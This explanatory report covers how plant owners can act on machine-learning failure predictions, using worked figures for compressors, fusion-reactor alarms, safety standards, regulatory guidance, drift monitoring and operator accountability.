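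The lower degrees need less evidence because their mistakes cost less. For the ten invented compressors, the estimated precision is about 11% to 33%. That range includes the 22.2% stopping threshold, so the owner can't use it to decide whether to stop. But the invented oil test pays for itself at any precision between 5% and 53%, which covers the whole estimated range, so the owner already has enough evidence to require the test after every alarm.

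Whether automatic load reduction is worthwhile depends more on the machine than on the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that running a compressor at reduced load for a week costs €30,000 in lost output and lets the crew catch half of the coming failures in time. Each failure caught saves €700,000, so the reduction pays when the probability of failure exceeds 30/(0.5 × 700), or 8.6%. If the crew catches only a fifth of the failures, the threshold rises to 21.4%, which is above the model's 18.4% precision, and the reduction no longer pays. The owner therefore needs to know whether a lower load slows the fault. Some compressors also become unstable at low flow, so the ordinary controller should block any reduction beyond a fixed limit, whatever the model's output.

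An automatic stop saves the time an operator would take to decide, but on the invented compressors that time is worth little. Waiting three days for an oil result costs about €66,000 less per alarm than stopping at once, even though some machines fail during the wait. If the model's precision were 60%, a silent trial could show after 15 alarms that they justify a stop. Nine correct alarms would put precision between 32% and 84%, a range wholly above the threshold. Ten compressors would take nearly four years to produce 15 alarms.

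One error can also trigger false stops on several machines at once. If a software update or a faulty gas analyser raises the predicted risk on all ten compressors, the model could shut down the whole station within a minute. A simple controller rule, such as letting the model stop only one compressor a day, limits the damage even if nobody foresaw the cause.

### When nobody has time to decide

The case for automation is strong in fusion reactors. When the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor, suddenly collapses, the heat and electromagnetic forces can damage the machine. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* requires a warning at least 40 milliseconds ahead, based on the minimum time the protection system needs to activate at ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. An operator could not read a screen in that time. Researchers have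 already trained random-forest models on large databases from two American reactors, DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod, and used them for real-time prediction.

The lack of time justifies automation but doesn't make the alarms accurate. The study tested several models on past experiments from three reactors, setting each model's threshold so that about 1% of normal experiments would trigger the alarm. It scored the alarms by F1, which combines precision and recall. A model would score 0.40 if it caught 40% of the collapses and 40% of its alarms were right. The best average scores were 0.31 on Alcator C-Mod, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.78 on China's EAST.

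The 1% limit is also less strict than it sounds. Normal experiments in the DIII-D test data lasted under four seconds on average, so one false alarm per 100 experiments amounts to about 220 false alarms per 24 hours of plasma. That rate may be tolerable for a reactor that runs for a few seconds at a time, but not for a compressor that runs all year. An owner told that a model has "1% false alarms" needs to know whether that means 1% of experiments, days or predictions.

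Chance in training also made a large difference. The researchers trained the best DIII-D model three times with the same settings but different random starting values, and its F1 scores were 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. Setting the thresholds on fewer than 1,200 experiments contributed to the spread. A vendor should therefore test the exact copy of the model that will run at the plant, with its final threshold, and test again after every retraining.

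Earlier warnings would leave time for gentler measures, such as a controlled reduction of the plasma current. But at a deadline of 300 milliseconds, no version of the study's leading method scored above 0.50 out of 1 for ranking. Because of the physics, fusion engineers must choose between an unreliable automatic response and none. A compressor operator with a seven-day prediction horizon has a better option, which is to check before shutting the machine down.

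### Starting a repair without stopping the machine

Novelis, a maker of rolled aluminium, connects its failure models to the software that schedules maintenance, as its head of data science, Agrawal, describes in *Closing the Insight-to-Action Gap*. A low-severity alert appears on a dashboard and may also go to the reliability engineer as a message. A high-severity alert automatically creates a work order and sends it to the right maintenance queue. The order lists the machine, the alert's type and severity, the sensor values at the time and the logic that triggered the alert.

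He argues that predictive maintenance fails mainly because nobody acts on alerts, and less because models are inaccurate. He reports that one installation on important mill equipment substantially reduced unplanned downtime and helped avoid a critical failure. He doesn't name the plant or give figures, and he works for the company, so this is weak evidence of the size of the benefit. The design is sensible, though, because a needless work order takes some of a technician's time, and the technician can find the machine healthy before anyone stops it.

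Even minor actions become a burden when most alarms are false. Agrawal warns that a work order for every threshold alarm would create a backlog and reduce trust, and he reserves automatic orders for high-confidence alerts.

Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, recommends a slower start. The software first produces only draft work orders, and the owner expands automation after validating the controls and risks. Reviewers judge separately whether the proposed repair suits the fault and whether the plant can carry it out at the time. This keeps a person in the process and gives the owner a record of rejected drafts to learn from. It also brings back some of the delay that Novelis tried to remove, which matters more for a fault that develops in hours than for one that takes weeks. For the compressors, reviewing about 13 drafts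 a year would take little work.

### Why safety trips stay separate

A safety trip must work even if everything else fails, including the model. It therefore has its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the machine. If the trip and the model shared one vibration sensor, a broken cable could leave both without a reading. The model may receive a copy of the trip's signals, but it should not be able to change the trip's limits, delay it or switch it off. A prediction can then stop the machine earlier than the trip would, but it cannot keep the machine running past the trip's limit.

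Engineers can also calculate how often a trip will fail. Suppose a stop valve sticks about once in 50 years and the crew tests it every year. A valve that sticks will do so, on average, halfway between two tests, so it spends half a year out of every 50 stuck:

probability of failing on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%

These figures are invented, but manufacturers can collect real failure rates from thousands of similar valves. A crew can test a valve by closing it, but to test a failure model the same way, they would have to wear out a bearing on purpose.

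IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, grade safety functions by this probability. When a function is seldom needed, the lowest grade requires it to fail in fewer than one demand in ten, and the next requires fewer than one in 100. The invented model misses one failure in ten, so it doesn't reach even the lowest grade. Showing with 95% confidence that a better model misses fewer than one in ten would require it to catch 29 failures in a row, which would take about 11 years on the ten compressors. The next grade would require 299 in a row, which would take about 115 years. The standards also set requirements for design and testing, which a model would have to meet however many failures it caught.

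#### Voting among sensors

A trip system must avoid both needless and missed shutdowns, and voting among sensors reduces both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor has a 1% chance of failing to register a dangerous reading and a 1% chance of falsely registering one.

| Sensors that must register danger | Trip fails when needed | Trip acts needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
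| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Three sensors with the same calibration error will be wrong together, and so will three copies of a model that read the same data. Software vendors sometimes offer a vote among several models as a safeguard. The vote deserves little trust unless the models use different training data and sensors, and the developers have checked how often the models make the same mistake.

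#### The danger of a needless stop

Stopping equipment has its own risks, so it isn't always the safer choice. Suddenly losing a compressor can upset the units that depend on it, and a restart puts people and equipment in conditions they seldom meet. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while staff were restarting a unit after maintenance. If every alarm stopped a compressor, the invented model at its supplied setting would cause about ten needless stops a year. An owner who sees those stops as merely cautious is overlooking the risk of ten restarts.

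### What the standards allow

IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning, and its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in any safety function above the lowest grade. The most detailed official treatment is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It says that established safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. Nemko, a certification company, notes that the document is guidance, with no mandatory requirements.

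TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function. Leaving aside AI that serves only as a design tool, the levels are:

- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is part of a safety system but makes no automatic decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly.
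- **D:** the AI is outside the safety system and separated well enough to have no effect on it.

The document's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of times a safety system has to act. A useful failure model lowers that number, so it fits the example, though most owners would probably place a maintenance model at level D. Suppose every failure that the compressor model doesn't prevent ends in a safety trip. With 90% recall and a timely response to every alarm, the ten compressors would need about one trip every four years. If recall fell to 50%, they would need 1.3 a year, five times as many. If the owner had meanwhile begun testing the trip systems less often because they rarely acted, those systems would also be less reliable when the extra demands came. It is safer to design and test the trip systems as if the model didn't exist.

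A second scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep-learning models will mostly fall into class II or III. At every level except D, the text offers no accepted way to use class III and allows only models whose learning ended before they went into service. A black-box model that keeps retraining itself on plant data therefore has no recognised use in or near a safety function.

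The document offers more support for combining AI with conventional protection. In one design, a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs or dangerous outputs and switches to a simple backup, which may just cut the power. Another lets the AI act freely within limits enforced by a conventional safety function, which would suit automatic load reduction. If the limits are too tight, however, the AI only does what the limiter would have done, and the owner gains nothing from it. Human supervision isn't a complete safeguard either. The document's example is a driver who doesn't know the road is icy and takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

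A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Engineers are to use it with the existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers all types of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Vendors who claim to follow the new specification should say which draft or edition they mean.

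### What government agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, is voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure. Its worked example is a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company aims to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that alarms come with enough context to act on.

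The example is a good guide to putting targets in writing before buying, but it lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. It sets no limit on missed failures and gives no number for "rare".

The guidance also helps owners judge whether false alarms are rare enough. CISA and its partners tell owners to find out how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. For the compressors, false alarms occur in about 2% of all machine-weeks, but only 0.5% of machine-weeks are followed by a failure. An owner who compared these rates would see that most alarms are false.

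The agencies also want owners to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI systems. For a compressor, that could mean fixed service intervals, ordinary vibration limits and daily rounds. This fallback works only if the owner keeps up the rounds while the model is working well and staff can still do the work. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills.

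The agencies warn that large language models can invent plausible but false information and almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants. An assistant that retrieves old work orders, like the one Löwenmark and colleagues built, doesn't conflict with that advice as long as a person checks what it retrieves. The agencies encourage owners to look at interpretable models and explanation tools, but say it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial plants. Tests of such tools have had mixed results, which supports that caution. An owner therefore shouldn't give a model more authority merely because it comes with explanations.

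#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used to run supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, and safety components of certain products that need an outside safety assessment. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

Whether the Act's high-risk duties apply to a failure model thus depends more on how it is used than on its algorithm. The duties probably do not cover a model that helps a factory schedule bearing replacements, but they probably cover one that automatically stops compressors in a public gas network to protect people. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a model that only advises staff but leads them to skip safety inspections when it gives no warning.

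Duties for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. The owner, as the user of the system, must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure, but the EU has postponed them. An owner signing a contract for several years should still settle whether the model counts as high-risk, because adding logs and oversight later may mean renegotiating with the vendor.

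### Noticing when the model has become less accurate

The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs start to differ from the training data, for instance because the season changes or a replacement sensor has a different electrical offset. In concept drift, the relationship between the readings and failure changes. If an owner fits stronger bearings, a vibration level that used to precede failure may become harmless.

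Software can detect data drift within days by comparing recent readings with the training data. Concept drift takes longer to detect because it shows up only in outcomes, which arrive slowly. In a normal quarter, the ten compressors would produce about three alarms. Eight or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of quarters, so eight is a reasonable trigger for a review. But if the false-positive rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the count would reach eight in only about 22% of quarters, and the owner would wait more than a year on average for the trigger.

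At 18.4% precision, a run of false alarms is weak evidence of drift, because even 15 in a row have about a 5% chance of occurring if the model's performance hasn't changed. Missed failures are stronger evidence, because a model with 90% recall misses two in a row only 1% of the time. After two consecutive misses, the model should lose any authority to shut down equipment automatically until someone has explained them.

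After a known change, such as a new gas supply, a replaced sensor, an overhaul or a software update, the owner should immediately restrict the model to advice or silent recording, because outcomes come too slowly to wait for. The model can regain its authority after engineers have replayed old failures through the new set-up and compared its live alarm rate with the expected one. Where possible, the software should apply the restriction automatically, for example by disabling automatic load reduction as soon as an input goes missing, but a named person should have to restore the model's authority.

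CISA and its partners also recommend monitoring the model's outputs. In their example of a maintenance model with read-only access to plant data, statistical limits flag unusual values of predicted downtime. These limits catch a model that suddenly predicts a failure for every machine. They can't distinguish a broken model from a real plant-wide problem, so a flag is a reason to check both the machines and the software.

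### Sayano-Shushenskaya and the duty to stop

On 17 August 2009, the cover of turbine 2 at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia tore loose. Water flooded the turbine hall and killed 75 people. Russia's industrial safety regulator, Rostekhnadzor, concluded that vibration had gradually cracked the studs that held the cover down. According to its report, the vibration reading at one bearing rose from 600 to 840 micrometres in the last minutes, against a permitted maximum of 160. The regulator held that the chief engineer should have stopped the turbine. It also found that staff made decisions without using a vibration monitoring system installed that year.

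Some engineers later questioned the reading, because the same sensor had reportedly shown strong vibration even when the turbine was stopped. A firm rule was needed either way. Someone should have stopped the turbine or, if the instrument was useless, been required to repair it or measure the vibration another way. No prediction was involved. The station already had a measured value at five times its limit and nothing that forced a response, so better software alone would not have helped.

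The flood also cut the station's power, and workers had to close the water intake gates by hand, more than an hour after the cover failed. A stop function is of little use if it depends on equipment that the accident destroys. In 2014 a Russian court sentenced the station's director and its chief engineer to six years in prison.

#### Who answers for the decision

CISA and its partners state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but that leaves open which humans. A fair division holds people responsible for the decisions they can make. The owner is responsible for the alarm threshold, the degree of authority and the resources for inspections. The vendor is responsible for the test results it supplied and for reporting faults it discovers. The operator is responsible for carrying out the agreed checks and acting on their results. An operator who was never told the model's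 precision can't reasonably be blamed for trusting it too much.

A log makes it possible to apply that division afterwards. For every alarm it should contain:

- the time, the sensor readings and the version of the model;
- the output, the threshold and any explanation on the screen;
- the checks, the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it;
- what the crew found and what happened to the machine.

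The operator should write down the reason for a decision before knowing the outcome, because a decision that ended badly tends to look careless in hindsight. The log should record software actions under a separate identity so that nobody mistakes them for an operator's. Recording the model's inputs also lets engineers rerun it after an accident and see what it would have produced with a different threshold.

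#### Protection for staff who stop in good faith

Operators who follow the rule perfectly will still stop some healthy machines and miss some failures. If the operators of the hypothetical compressors order an oil test after every alarm and stop only when it is positive, they would make about three stops a year, on average one of them for a healthy machine. Roughly every second year, a compressor would fail after a negative test. An owner who reprimands operators for either result punishes them for following the rule, and they will soon start guessing what the manager wants instead.

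The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work lets workers take appropriate steps themselves when they face serious and imminent danger and can't reach their superior. They must not suffer any disadvantage for it unless they acted carelessly. A black-box prediction that equipment will fail next week will rarely count as imminent danger, and the directive doesn't cover shutdowns that only protect equipment.

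The owner's rules should allow the operator on duty to stop a machine without asking permission, and require that the decision be judged by what the operator knew at the time. The same protection should apply to an operator who completed the checks and kept the machine running. Otherwise, staff will stop machines for every alarm to protect themselves. Restarting needs a stricter rule, because by then there is time to think. A manager who wants to restart the machine before the checks are complete should have to order it in writing and give the reason.
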